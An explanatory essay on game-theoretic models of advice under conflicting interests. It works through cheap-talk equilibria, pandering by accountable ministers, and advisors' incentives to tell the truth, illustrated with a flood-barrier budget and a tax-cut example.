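# Truthful advice to decision-makers who answer for outcomes

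## The basic model of advice that cannot be checked

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that deals with advice between people who want different things. An adviser knows a fact, and a decision-maker makes a choice that affects them both. Economists and political scientists have used such models since the early 1980s to study lobbyists, legislative committees, stock analysts and policy advisers. They ask how much of what the adviser knows will reach the decision-maker when the adviser can say anything.

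Suppose an official advises a minister on how much to spend on a flood barrier, from nothing to €300 million. He has studied the river, the soil and the contractors' prices, and knows which sum would serve the public best. The minister does not know and has no time to find out. The official sends her a recommendation, and she sets the budget. Some years later the barrier holds, fails or turns out to be far too large, and parliament and the voters decide whether she keeps her post.

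The official is the *advisor*, who holds private information and sends a report. The minister is the *evaluator*, who reads the report, decides, and answers for the outcome. Parliament and the voters are the *reviewing body*. The *state*, here the right sum of money, is the fact that determines which decision is best. Problems with the official's advice arise even in the basic model, which leaves out the reviewing body and assumes that the minister wants the right budget.

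### Cheap talk, bias and equilibrium

The official's report is *cheap talk* if it takes no effort or expense to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. A university degree, by contrast, takes years of effort, and an employer can learn something from the fact that a candidate made that effort. A sentence in a memo takes the same effort to write whether it is true or false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) places cheap talk at one end of a range and evidence that nobody can fake at the other, with most real reports somewhere between.

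*Bias* is the gap between the decision the advisor wants and the one best for the evaluator, given the same facts. Suppose the official always wants to spend €15 million more than the right sum, perhaps because he likes large works or because his department grows with them. His interests still partly match the minister's, since both want to spend more when the river is more dangerous. The minister knows everything except the state, including the size of his bias.

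To predict what the two will do, theorists look for a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a stable pattern of play with three properties. First, the official reports in the way that serves him best, given how the minister reads reports. Second, she makes the best decision she can, given what she believes after reading his report. Third, she knows which report he sends in each state, and she forms her beliefs from this using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The third property means that the official cannot systematically fool her, because she expects any exaggeration.

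An equilibrium is *informative* if the minister learns something about the state from the reports, and *truthful* if she learns everything the official knows. In a *babbling* equilibrium, the official writes the same memo whatever he has found, and the minister ignores it. Neither has a reason to change, because she has nothing to learn from the memo and he would gain nothing by writing a better one. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk always allows a babbling equilibrium, so even two people with identical interests can fail to communicate.

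### Why the official cannot simply report the figure

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model from which most later work starts. (Green and Stokey arrived at a similar one independently, in an article that circulated in 1981.) In its standard example the state t is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. For the flood barrier, 0 stands for no spending and 1 for the full €300 million. The evaluator picks a decision y on the same scale, and the payoffs are

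evaluator: −(y − t)²

advisor: −(y − t − b)²

where b is the bias. The minister wants y to equal t, and the official wants it to equal t + b. Because the losses are squares, a miss of €20 million hurts four times as much as a miss of €10 million. Two consequences do most of the work below. The minister's best budget is always the average of the sums she still thinks possible, and the official, when he compares two budgets, prefers whichever lies closer to his own ideal.

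Let b be 1/20, which is €15 million in the example, and suppose that the minister takes every report at face value. The right sum is €120 million. If the official reports €120 million, she spends €15 million less than he wants, so he reports €135 million instead and gets exactly what he wants. The minister can foresee this and decide to subtract €15 million from whatever he reports, but then he will report €150 million.

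A cleverer code does not help either. In a truthful equilibrium, the official sends a different report for each state, in whatever words, and the minister decodes each one correctly. But then an official who knows that the right sum is 120 can send the report for 135, and the minister will spend 135. The same argument holds for any bias, even one euro, so no equilibrium is fully truthful when b is above zero.

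### Why a coarse report survives

Now suppose the official can say only "low" or "high", with a cut point x between them. If the minister hears "low", she knows the state lies between 0 and x and picks the middle, x/2. If she hears "high", she picks the middle of the upper range, (x + 1)/2.

For this to be an equilibrium, the official must want to say "low" in every state below x and "high" in every state above it. Exactly at x he must therefore be indifferent, which means that his ideal decision, x + b, lies halfway between the two decisions on offer:

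x + b = ½ [x/2 + (x + 1)/2]

The solution is x = 1/2 − 2b. Nannicini (2014) works through the same case, with a politician and a policy adviser, in *Government 2005*, a set of Harvard lecture slides. With b = 1/20, the cut is at 0.4, or €120 million, and the minister spends €60 million after "low" and €210 million after "high".

Suppose the official finds that the right sum is 110, but he would like 125. Saying "low" gets him 60, which is 65 too little, and saying "high" gets him 210, which is 85 too much. He says "low", which is true, because the only exaggeration available would leave him further from the sum he wants. Coarse reports can stay truthful where exact ones cannot because they rule out the small exaggerations that would benefit the official.

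The same reasoning limits how precise the reports can be. For any two neighbouring budgets that the minister might choose, there is a state at which the official is indifferent between them. The lower budget is an average of states below that point, so it cannot be higher than that point. The official's ideal budget there is b above the point and halfway between the two budgets. The higher budget must therefore exceed the lower one by at least 2b. With a bias of €15 million, any two budgets that his reports can bring about are at least €30 million apart, so only a limited number fit between €0 and €300 million.

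### Three messages and no more

With more than two messages the indifference condition has to hold at every cut point. Write the cut points as t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 at the bottom and the last one equal to 1. The minister's decision after each message is the middle of its interval, so yⱼ = (tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2. The official's indifference at each cut requires tⱼ + b = (yⱼ + yⱼ₊₁)/2. Putting the first formula into the second and rearranging gives

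tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk explains this without algebra. If two neighbouring intervals had the same length, the official at the cut between them would prefer the upper decision because of his bias. To make him indifferent, the midpoint between the two decisions has to move up by b. With the lower interval fixed, this means the upper decision must rise by 2b. Since that decision is the middle of its interval, the interval's far end must move up by 4b.

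With b = 1/20 each interval is 1/5 longer than the last. Call the length of the first one d. Three intervals must fill the whole range:

d + (d + 1/5) + (d + 2/5) = 1

So 3d = 2/5 and d = 2/15. The first cut point is 2/15 and the second is 2/15 + 2/15 + 1/5 = 7/15. The official therefore reports that the right sum is below €40 million, between 40 and 140, or above 140, and the minister spends 20, 90 or 220. At each cut point, the official is indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. At a true figure of 40 he wants 55, which is 35 away from both 20 and 90. At 140 he wants 155, which is 65 away from both 90 and 220.

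Four messages would require 4d + 6/5 = 1, which makes d negative, so this official can send at most three. In general, k messages are possible only if b is smaller than 1/(2k(k − 1)). The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. An official who wants at least €75 million too much cannot tell the minister anything. To send ten messages, his bias would have to be under about €1.7 million.

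The intervals also differ in width, from €40 million for the lowest to €160 million for the highest. An advisor who always wants more is most precise when he recommends a small sum, because that recommendation goes against his own inclination. When he asks for a lot, the minister learns only that the sum lies in roughly the upper half of the range.

Each of this official's three reports is true, so he is not lying. But the minister would not believe him if he gave an exact report. The equilibrium is informative but not truthful in the sense defined above.

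### What the vagueness costs, and whom

With b = 1/20, there are three equilibria: babbling, two messages and three messages. The table compares them with full truth, which is not an equilibrium. For each party, the "typical miss" is the square root of the average squared distance between the actual budget and the one that party wants.

| Reporting | Budgets chosen (€ million) | Minister's typical miss | Official's typical miss |
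|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 150 | 87 | 88 |
| Two messages | 60 or 210 | 46 | 48 |
| Three messages | 20, 90 or 220 | 38 | 41 |
| Full truth | the right sum | 0 | 15 |

The official's bias towards higher spending hurts him nearly as much as it hurts the minister. The average budget is €150 million in every row, so the bias never raises average spending and only makes the budgets less accurate. If he could commit in advance to reporting the exact figure, his typical miss would fall from 41 to 15. But once he has seen the figure, he would want to add to it, and the minister knows that.

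Both parties also prefer three messages to two, and two to babbling, at least before the official learns the state. Crawford and Sobel proved this more generally, under some further assumptions about preferences. They also showed that if the players settle on the finest equilibrium, the evaluator does better the closer the advisor's preferences are to hers. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, but the theorem holds. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to those statements and repairs the proof.

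It is less clear that people will settle on the finest equilibrium, because babbling also meets the definition of an equilibrium. Sobel describes one argument for the finest, which he developed with Chen and Kartik. Suppose the official finds that the barrier is worth nothing, so that t = 0 and his ideal spending is €15 million. If he could prove this, the minister would spend nothing and he would miss his ideal by 15. Under babbling she spends 150, and with two messages she spends 60 when he says "low", so in both cases he would rather prove what he found. With three messages she spends 20, only 5 from his ideal, so he would rather not prove it. Only the finest equilibrium passes this test. The test is reasonable, but the rules of the game don't force the players to respect it.

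The minister could instead let the official set the budget himself. He would overspend by €15 million every time, which is less than the €38 million she would miss by if she kept the decision. Nannicini notes that delegating beats every cheap-talk equilibrium as long as the bias is not too large. But a minister who delegates a decision is usually still blamed if it turns out badly.

### A project that is either built or not

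Many decisions offer no choice of scale. The minister may have to approve or reject a fixed design. Suppose the project has a 40 percent chance of being *good* and is otherwise *bad*. She gains 1 if she builds a good project, loses 1 if she builds a bad one, and gets 0 if she rejects it, so she builds only if she thinks the chance of a good project is at least one half. The official knows whether the project is good, but he gets 1 if she builds it and 0 if she does not, so he wants it built either way.

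If she believes him when he says "good", he will say it whether the project is good or bad. Feddersen and Gradwohl give the general reason in *Decentralized Advice*: if some message could persuade the decision-maker that the news was good, the sender would also use it when the news was bad. Because he always says "good", Bayes' rule puts the probability that the project is good, once she has heard him, at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), which is still 40 percent. She learns nothing from the report and rejects the project.

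Both of them lose by this. If the official were truthful, the minister would build in the 40 percent of cases where the project is good, and each would expect a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0. But whether the official loses depends on how likely the minister thought a good project was before hearing any advice. If the chance had been 60 percent, she would have built even without useful advice. Her expected payoff would be 0.2, against 0.6 with the truth, but he would get his project every time and so lose nothing by not being believed.

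This result is worse for the minister than the one for the budget, and the cause is more than a larger bias. The official who wanted an extra €15 million still wanted a small barrier on a tame river, so the minister could learn something from his advice. The second official wants the project in every state. Nannicini lists three conditions that cheap talk must meet to be informative: the advisor must want different decisions in different states, the evaluator must too, and their wishes must not be completely opposed. The second official fails the first condition.

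Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that an advisor whose wishes do not depend on the state may still convey some information, provided that he is indifferent among all the reports he ever sends. When there are only two possible decisions, he is indifferent only if every report leads to the same chance of building, so what the minister learns from him never changes what she does.

Now suppose that the official, like her, wants good projects built and bad ones rejected. He can then tell her the truth, and she can act on it. In the two-state version, a change in what the advisor wants can therefore take the report directly from worthless to fully truthful.

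So far, the minister has cared only about getting the decision right, and the official only about which decision she takes. Parliament and the voters have played no part. Once they can remove her for a bad result, she also has a reason to care how her decision will look. The official may care who holds her post next year, and his report can affect that as well as the decision. What happens to his advice when a reviewing body will judge her by the result?

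## What it means for an evaluator to answer for outcomes

Suppose careful studies give the flood barrier a 90 percent chance of holding. The minister approves it, and it fails in its third winter. Parliament and the voters can judge her in several ways. Under *outcome accountability*, the reviewing body keeps, removes, rewards or punishes her according to how the decision turned out, so the failure counts against her. If the reviewing body judges her action instead, it asks only whether she should have approved the barrier, and it may decide that long before the barrier fails. If it judges her procedure, she passes, because she commissioned the studies, read them and heard the objections.

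A minister can also care about the result without answering to anyone for it. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) assumes that every office-holder has two motives. She wants to leave a legacy by being the one who makes the decision she thinks best, and she wants to stay in office for its own sake. A minister whom nobody can remove still has the legacy motive. Outcome accountability also gives a minister who cares only about keeping her post a reason to get the decision right, but this depends on the reviewing body seeing the result in time and being able to tell bad decisions from bad luck.

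### Discipline and selection

The power to remove a minister can improve decisions through *discipline*, by giving the minister in office a reason to decide well, and through *selection*, by letting voters replace a bad minister with someone who may be better. Nannicini sets out a two-period model by Besley in which both effects are easy to calculate. Some ministers are *congruent*, meaning they want what the public wants. The others are *dissonant* and gain privately from the wrong decision, perhaps because a contractor rewards them for it. Voters see the outcome of the first decision, then keep or replace the minister.

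Suppose half of all ministers are congruent and half are dissonant. A dissonant minister's private gain from a wrong decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so it averages 5. Being in office is worth another 3 per period, and she values next period's benefits at three quarters of today's. A second term, in which she can safely take her private gain, is therefore worth 0.75 × (5 + 3) = 6 to her. She decides well in the first term whenever the gain on offer is below 6, which happens 60 percent of the time. The first decision is therefore right in 80 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent if voters could not remove ministers. In the other 20 percent, voters see a bad result and bring in a new minister, who is congruent half the time. This raises the share of congruent ministers in the second term from 50 to 60 percent.

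More discipline means less selection here. If being in office is worth 7 instead of 3, a second term is worth 9, and dissonant ministers behave well 90 percent of the time. The first decision is right in 95 percent of cases, but only 52.5 percent of second-term ministers are congruent, because so few dissonant ministers have revealed themselves. Voters still gain on balance in this model.

*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) presents a model in which voters can lose when a minister works harder. The minister does not know her own ability, and results depend on ability, effort and luck. Suppose that with little effort an able minister delivers results worth 6 on average and a weak one 2, while with great effort they deliver 8 and 7. Hard work improves the results but shrinks the gap between the two ministers from 4 to 1, which luck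 can easily hide. Voters then find it harder to tell whom to keep, and this loss can outweigh the gain from better results. This happens only when effort substitutes for ability, as when a minister without good relations in the civil service has to supervise it closely. Where effort adds more to an able minister's results than to a weak one's, voters gain because hard work both improves results and makes ability easier to see.

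### When the minister ignores good advice

In the examples so far, voters saw a result before they voted. But a barrier may stand for ten years before a serious flood tests it, and the next election will come sooner. Maskin and Tirole first study the case in which voters see the minister's decision but learn nothing about whether it was right.

The project from the previous section has a 40 percent chance of being good and must be either built or rejected. The voters know only this figure, so they favour rejection. The minister knows whether the project is good. Maskin and Tirole assume that she knows, but in this example a truthful official has told her. We also assume that 70 percent of ministers are congruent, meaning that they want what informed voters would want, and that the rest want the opposite.

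A minister gets 1 point for taking the decision she prefers and a further benefit, R, from each period in office. She values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, so a second period in office is worth 0.9 × (1 + R) to her, which is more than 1 if R is above about 0.11. Even a small benefit from office can therefore lead her to give up her preferred decision today to keep her post, because keeping it also lets her make the next decision.

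If R is above that threshold, every minister rejects the project, whatever the official reports. Even a congruent minister who shares the official's aims rejects it when his truthful report has shown her that the project is good. She is *pandering*, which means choosing what will look good to the judge when the facts favour something else. The voters keep her in office but learn nothing about her, since every minister would have done the same.

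If R is below the threshold, ministers act on what they know. Congruent ministers build good projects and reject bad ones, and the others do the reverse. By Bayes' rule, rejecting the project raises the probability that a minister is congruent from 70 to 78 percent, and building it lowers the probability to 61 percent. A newcomer has a 70 percent chance of being congruent, so voters do better to keep a minister who rejects the project and remove one who builds it. They therefore remove some ministers who built a good project on good advice.

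The table shows how often the two decisions are right for the public under different arrangements. In the rows where the minister badly wants to stay, R is 1, so a second term is worth 1.8 points.

| Who decides, and what voters see before the election | First decision right | Second decision right | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters decide by referendum | 60% | 60% | 1.20 |
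| A minister nobody can remove | 70% | 70% | 1.40 |
| A minister who cares little about her post; voters see the decision | 70% | 74% | 1.44 |
| A minister who badly wants to stay; voters see the decision | 60% | 70% | 1.30 |
| A minister who badly wants to stay; voters see the result | 100% | 70% | 1.70 |

Fear of removal also makes advice worth less to the minister. Without advice, she would reject the project and be wrong 40 percent of the time, so a congruent minister whom nobody can remove would give up to 0.4 points to learn the truth. One who faces an election would give only about 0.06, even if the post has no perks. Only a report that the project is good could change her decision, and she would lose her post if she acted on it. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions are better left to officials who do not face election. They add that a minister who panders would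 gladly pay for an opinion poll.

Evidence shows that elected and appointed officials behave differently. In American states where judges must win re-election, people file more employment discrimination charges, and Besley and Payne attribute this to the judges' incentives. Consumers in states that elect their utility regulators pay less for electricity. Neither finding establishes that elected officials make worse decisions. Low electricity prices, for example, may be what the public needs.

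### Seeing the decision but not its consequences

In the last row of the table, voters learn before the election whether the first decision was right. A minister who is not congruent would gain 1 point by deciding wrongly but lose a second term worth 1.8, so she decides correctly. Maskin and Tirole show that a minister who badly wants to stay in office always makes the right decision if voters are likely enough to learn the result.

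If the voters see neither the decision nor its result, nothing the minister does can affect her chances of staying. She therefore follows her own judgement, and 1.40 of the two decisions are right on average. The figure falls to 1.30 if the voters see only the decision, and rises to 1.70 if they see the result. Showing voters only the decision is worse than showing them nothing here because the minister's judgement is right 70 percent of the time and public opinion 60 percent. If public opinion were the better guide, showing voters the decision would help them.

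Prat (2005) makes a similar argument in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* about an expert who wants to appear competent. If the person judging him sees his action but not its consequences, the expert may disregard private information that points to an unusual choice, because that choice would make him seem incompetent. The minister's official could supply such information. A law that requires her to publish every decision immediately may therefore reduce her use of his reports, unless the public learns the consequences before it judges her.

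In a model that Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts published in 2001, voters are also looking for ability. A Stanford GSB article (2011) explains the model's result by an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters need less convincing that a popular choice was right, so a politician who expects them not to find out whether it was right will make that choice even if it is probably wrong.

Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, extends the same model by letting voters choose how much effort to put into learning a decision's consequences. When learning them takes moderate effort, voters generally look harder after an unpopular decision than after a popular one. Their attention may make the politician more truthful, but it can also lead a strong incumbent to choose a popular policy because nobody will examine it, and a weak one to gamble on a policy that attracts attention.

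Results also depend on things that no minister controls. Late in 2014 the Georgian lari fell sharply against the dollar, and many Georgians who earned lari owed their banks dollars. They turned against the government, although the dollar was rising against all currencies and an independent central bank set monetary policy. In another of Devdariani's models, the politician can see such a shock coming, while voters notice only how well off they are. If the shock is very large, his decision cannot change the vote, and if it is small, his best chance is to get the decision right, so he doesn't pander in either case. He may pander if the shock is medium-sized. When a bad shock is coming, the popular choice may be his only chance of staying in office, and when a good one is coming, that choice protects him if his own information is wrong. Overall, voters are worse off because he can foresee the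 shock.

The pressure to be popular can also distort the advice that politicians give one another. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, models a legislature whose members each hold some private evidence and answer to different constituencies. Under certain conditions, members misrepresent their evidence in private discussion to get their colleagues to adopt a popular policy, since voters will see the policy even though they don't see the discussion.

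### Officials who correct a pandering minister

If the minister panders, a well-meaning official might try to correct the policy himself. Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024), in *The Unelected Hand?*, ask what happens when he has the power to do so. Suppose the government must decide whether to cut a tax on large companies. The minister and the official both know which choice is right, but voters see only the final policy. Good ministers and officials want the right policy, while bad ones earn private rewards from the tax cut. If the official and the minister disagree, the official's choice prevails with some probability, which measures his influence.

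Voters associate tax cuts of this kind with politicians captured by special interests. In what Lodato and colleagues call a pandering equilibrium, voters keep a minister if the tax stays and remove her if it falls. A good minister who badly wants to stay in office therefore leaves the tax alone even when she should cut it. If a good official overrules her, the public gets the right policy, but voters remove a good minister. When the tax ought to stay, a bad minister may still try to cut it. If the official stops her, the public again gets the right policy, but voters re-elect a bad minister because they think she chose to leave the tax alone.

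The official thus has to weigh today's policy against who will be minister tomorrow. If a good minister might lose her post over a tax cut that is right, he compares the harm of leaving the cut out now with the harm that a bad minister might do later. Suppose that half of all ministers are good, and that the official thinks this one is good with a probability of 70 percent because she proposed to leave the tax alone. In the next period the cut will be right or wrong with equal probability. He wins 40 percent of disagreements, so a bad minister would get her way in the other 60 percent. Keeping this minister then reduces the risk of a wrong tax cut next period by

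0.5 × 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.06

He should accommodate her only if a wrong tax cut would do about 17 times as much harm as leaving out a right one, and otherwise he should correct her. When the two errors are about equally harmful, good officials always correct in this equilibrium. To illustrate the opposite case, Lodato and colleagues assumed that one error was 500 times as harmful as the other.

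Giving such officials some power can still help voters. When an official has a lot of influence, a minister of either kind has less control over the next decision, so a good minister has less reason to pander by sacrificing the right policy for a second term. In one example, with half of ministers good and both policies equally likely to be right, good ministers stop pandering once the official wins more than 40 percent of disagreements. Voters sometimes do best when officials have moderate influence, enough to stop the pandering but not so much that a bad official can do great damage. With other numbers, voters do best when officials have either no influence or complete control. Officials' influence can also improve or worsen the mix of ministers who stay in office.

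Lodato and colleagues' final version (2026) adds that good officials may "force" pandering. The 2024 draft describes similar behaviour, in which a good minister proposes the tax cut because it is right and the official tries to block it so that the voters will keep her.

These results depend on voters not knowing which policies the minister and the official each wanted. If voters could see the minister's own proposal, the official could still change the policy but not the outcome of the election.

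### Advice as cover

A minister who must answer to others can use advice to persuade them as well as to inform herself. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, study how this affects her choice of advisor. In their model, a project needs parliament's approval, and only the advisor learns its general benefit. Each person judges the project by this benefit plus a personal leaning for or against it, and everyone knows everyone else's leaning. The advisor calls the project "good" if he would want it himself and "bad" if not.

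Suppose that the benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between −€100 million and +€100 million. The minister leans towards the project by €40 million, so she wants to build whenever the benefit is above −€40 million. Parliament leans against it by the same amount, so it approves the project only if the expected benefit is at least €40 million. If parliament had no say, the minister would choose an advisor with her own leaning, because he would recommend the project exactly when she would want to build. But the benefit averages only €30 million when he recommends the project, so parliament votes no even after a favourable report.

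She does better with a more sceptical advisor who leans towards the project by only 20 million. He recommends it when the benefit is above −20, which makes the average 40, just enough for parliament to agree. The price of this is that he sometimes advises against projects that she would have liked. If parliament always accepted the advice, her expected gain would be €49 million with the like-minded advisor and €48 million with the sceptic. So she gives up €1 million of expected gain for a recommendation that parliament will accept. (Letterie and Swank also let the minister be unsure how opposed parliament is, which makes her choice a compromise between the two aims.)

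The sceptic's approval persuades parliament because he would have rejected some projects that the like-minded advisor would have approved. The minister therefore cannot get this political cover without accepting a real risk that the sceptic will say no.

*Don't blame me* (Fishman and Klunover, 2023) examines whether a politician gains from having a loyal advisor to blame. The politician chooses between a loyal expert and an independent one, and he knows which is more competent, but the voters do not. The voters learn what the independent expert advised. The loyal expert's advice can stay secret, so the politician can blame him if things go badly. In equilibrium, under majority rule, choosing the loyal expert and trying to shift the blame onto him does not increase the politician's chances of re-election. The voters judge the excuse in light of the politician's choice of expert as well as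 the outcome.

Lodato and colleagues note that politicians often blame officials anyway. The politicians may be wrong about what blaming officials achieves, or real voters may think less carefully about why a minister chose a certain expert. Fishman and Klunover's result applies to voters who use Bayes' rule correctly.

### Judging how the minister decided

In most of these models, the minister makes perfect use of what she knows, and accountability changes only what she wants to do with it. Psychologists have asked whether it also changes how well people think. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had participants invest a company's money in one of two products, told them their choice had gone badly, and then let them invest again. Participants who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less new money into the failing product than those who expected to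 be judged on the results. Someone who must answer for a poor result may keep spending in the hope of reversing it.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of such research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that the effects depend heavily on the conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know and who cares how they reached it. If they already know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. This resembles pandering, but it does not require an election.

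*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a later and much longer test, a ten-month tournament that randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively, and a combination of the two systems kept some of the advantages of each.

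Differences in how quickly results arrive and how many there are help reconcile these findings. A forecaster in a tournament answers many questions and soon learns the answers, so luck matters less and less to the score. A minister may approve only one flood barrier in her career, and her successor may be in office when the flood comes. To judge her before then, parliament can examine how she used the official's advice, but it needs a record of what he told her.

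## The advisor's two motives, this decision and the evaluator's future

A record of the official's advice helps parliament only if the advice was honest. The official knows that his advice will affect whether the minister builds the barrier and, once the result is known, whether she keeps her post. In the basic model, he cared only about whether the barrier was built. An official who has worked with a minister for years and hopes to continue also cares whether she keeps her post, and this can lead him to tell her the truth about a project he badly wants.

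### One report, two effects

Di Maggio (2009), in *Accountability and Cheap Talk*, names these two motives. The *influence effect* is the advisor's gain from steering the present decision. The *manipulation effect* is his gain from changing, through the report, whether the evaluator keeps her post. The evaluators are politicians who answer for whether their decisions were correct. In this model, the manipulation effect favours the truth. Di Maggio shows that a truth-revealing equilibrium exists, and that reports are informative when the manipulation effect outweighs the influence effect.

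In the flood barrier example, suppose the project is bad but the official wants it built. If he calls it good, the minister builds it, it fails, and the voters remove her. If he values her staying in office more than he values the project, he does better to tell her it is bad.

The politicians in Di Maggio's model differ from one another, and he finds that voters gain from this because decisions are better informed. If all politicians were the same, voters would have no reason to replace one with another, and the threat of removal would have little effect.

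Di Maggio also lets the politician delegate a decision to the expert. In the basic model, a minister did better to let an advisor with a small bias set the budget. An accountable minister also has to consider what voters will infer about her if she delegates. Because of this signal, only corrupt or incompetent incumbents delegate the second-period decision in Di Maggio's model.

### How much he must care about her future

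A simple inequality, which illustrates the trade-off and does not belong to any particular model, shows when the official will tell the truth:

δ(q_T − q_F)V ≥ g

Here g is what he gains now from a false report, and V is the value to him of having this minister next year instead of her successor. The chance that she stays is q_T if he tells the truth and q_F if he lies. δ is the weight he puts on next year compared with this year. The left side is the manipulation effect and the right side is the influence effect.

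Suppose the project is bad, and the official gains 1 point if the minister builds it. If he tells her the truth, she rejects it, and the voters keep her with a probability of 80 percent. If he calls it good, she builds it. The project always fails before the election, and then they keep her with a probability of only 20 percent. Keeping her is worth 2 points to him, and he values next year at 90 percent of this one. The left side is

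0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.08

This is slightly more than the 1 point he would gain from the lie, so he tells the truth.

Now suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that the project fails before the election. If it has not failed by then, the voters treat the minister as they would have if she had rejected it. Her chance of staying after a false report rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the left side falls to

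0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.54

The official now lies. He would be honest only if her staying were worth at least 3.7 points to him, twice the 1.85 that was enough when a failure was certain to show. If her staying were still worth 2 points, a failure would need at least a 93 percent chance of showing to keep him honest.

This works even if nobody catches the official lying. The voters only need to see that the project was bad and blame the minister for it. If anything else keeps the project from affecting her future in office, the official is free to lie. She may be about to retire, or so popular that one failure would not matter. A currency shock like Georgia's may be large enough to decide the election whatever she does. In each case, q_T and q_F are nearly equal.

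Telling the decision-maker the truth about a good project can also lower her chance of staying in office, if voters see only that she built something and dislike it. An official who wants to keep her then has a reason to hide the truth. In Lodato and colleagues' paper, good officials have the same motive when they block a justified tax cut to protect a good minister.

V may be small for an official who cares only about policy. In the tax example, keeping a minister who was probably good reduced the risk of a wrong tax cut by just 6 percentage points. V could be much larger if she has promised him a promotion or they run a scheme together. It could also be zero, if he would get on just as well with her successor.

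### An official with a stake in the minister

The inequality takes the chances of staying as given. A full model has to explain them, because voters consider what the minister must have known before deciding whom to keep. Tomori (2013), in *The Impact of Re-election Concerns on Truth-telling in a Cheap-Talk Model*, does this for an official in a merit-based civil service, who keeps his own job whoever wins the election. Tomori gives Japan and England as examples of countries where such officials play a key role.

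The model has two terms with an election between them. In each term, the minister builds or rejects a project. The project is more likely to be bad than good, and only the official knows which. *Good* ministers are independent of the interest group that profits from building, while *bad* ones are close to it. The official knows which kind he works for, but the voters do not.

| | If the minister builds | If she rejects | If she wins a second term |
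|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | gain if the project is good, lose if it is bad | 0 | no separate gain |
| Official | I | 0 | B |
| Good minister | the voters' gain or loss, plus I | 0 | no separate gain |
| Bad minister | I | 0 | R |

The official gains I from any project, good or bad, because he wants a larger budget. R stands for the status and privileges of office. B is the official's gain from having the same minister for another term, which Tomori attributes to collusion between them. Tomori cites work on Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which ruled for decades and kept civil servants obedient partly by promising them jobs after they left government.

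In the first term, the official reports that the project is good or bad, and the minister decides. The voters see what happened and estimate the probability that she is good. She then faces a challenger whose probability of being good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Voters elect whichever of the two is more likely to be good, so the minister's chance of staying in office equals their estimate. If they put it at 60 percent, she beats the 60 percent of possible challengers who look worse.

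### The last period

Tomori solves the model backwards, starting with the second term. No election follows that term, so the official's report can no longer affect whether the minister stays. As in the basic model, the official then wants the project built in every state, so his report is worthless.

A good minister therefore ignores him and rejects every project, even those that would have served the public, because building does more harm than good on average. A bad minister builds everything. The voters foresee this, so they want a good minister in the second term even though she will learn nothing from her official.

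The end of the relationship also distorts advice when the disagreement is milder. *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias* (Valsecchi, 2023) presents a two-period model in which an expert and a decision-maker disagree about how precise the expert's probability assessments are. In the last period the expert announces more extreme forecasts than he believes, and he never reveals everything he knows.

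The last period can also undermine honesty in earlier ones. Suppose the official tells the truth this year only so that the minister will trust him next year. If next year is the last, she will not trust him then anyway, so he has no reason to be honest this year either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. It does not apply to Tomori's official, because he receives B when the minister stays, whether or not she believes him in her second term.

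Now suppose that there is no last period, and that the official advises the same minister every year on a new project like the one in the basic model, which is good with a probability of 40 percent. She trusts him until a project that he called good turns out to be bad, and after that she never listens to him again. As before, each of them can expect 0.4 points a year while she trusts him and nothing once she stops. If he values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the trust he would lose by lying is worth 3.6 points to him. The lie would gain him only 1, so he tells the truth. He would do so as long as he valued next year at 71 percent of this year or more.

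*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) questions whether she could carry out this threat. Doing so after a lie would leave both of them with nothing in every later year, when each could get 0.4 a year by starting again. They can talk freely, so he can apologise, and she would gain by accepting. But if he expects her to accept, the threat will not stop him from lying.

The article therefore looks at agreements that are *weakly renegotiation-proof*. Under such an agreement, the two never reach a point where both would rather switch to another course of play within the same agreement. The article's main result is that the evaluator always does worse under these agreements than in the best equilibrium she could have if her threats were believed, by an amount that does not shrink to zero. Endless repetition therefore restores less honesty than the simple account of lost trust suggests.

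An election adds a punishment that the official and the minister cannot agree to waive. If voters remove the minister over a failed project, it makes no difference whether she has forgiven the official. Tomori's result for the first term depends on this.

### When the minister badly wants to stay

Suppose that 60 percent of ministers are good (θ = 0.6 in Tomori's notation), that the official values the next term at 90 percent of the present one (δ = 0.9), and that he gains 1 point from a project (I = 1).

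The first case is a bad minister who values a second term so much that she follows honest advice. If good and bad ministers both follow it, voters learn nothing about her from a successful project or a rejected one. They still think she is good with a probability of 60 percent, so that is her chance of staying. If a project fails, they conclude that she is bad, since a good minister with an honest official would not have built it, and her chance of staying falls to zero.

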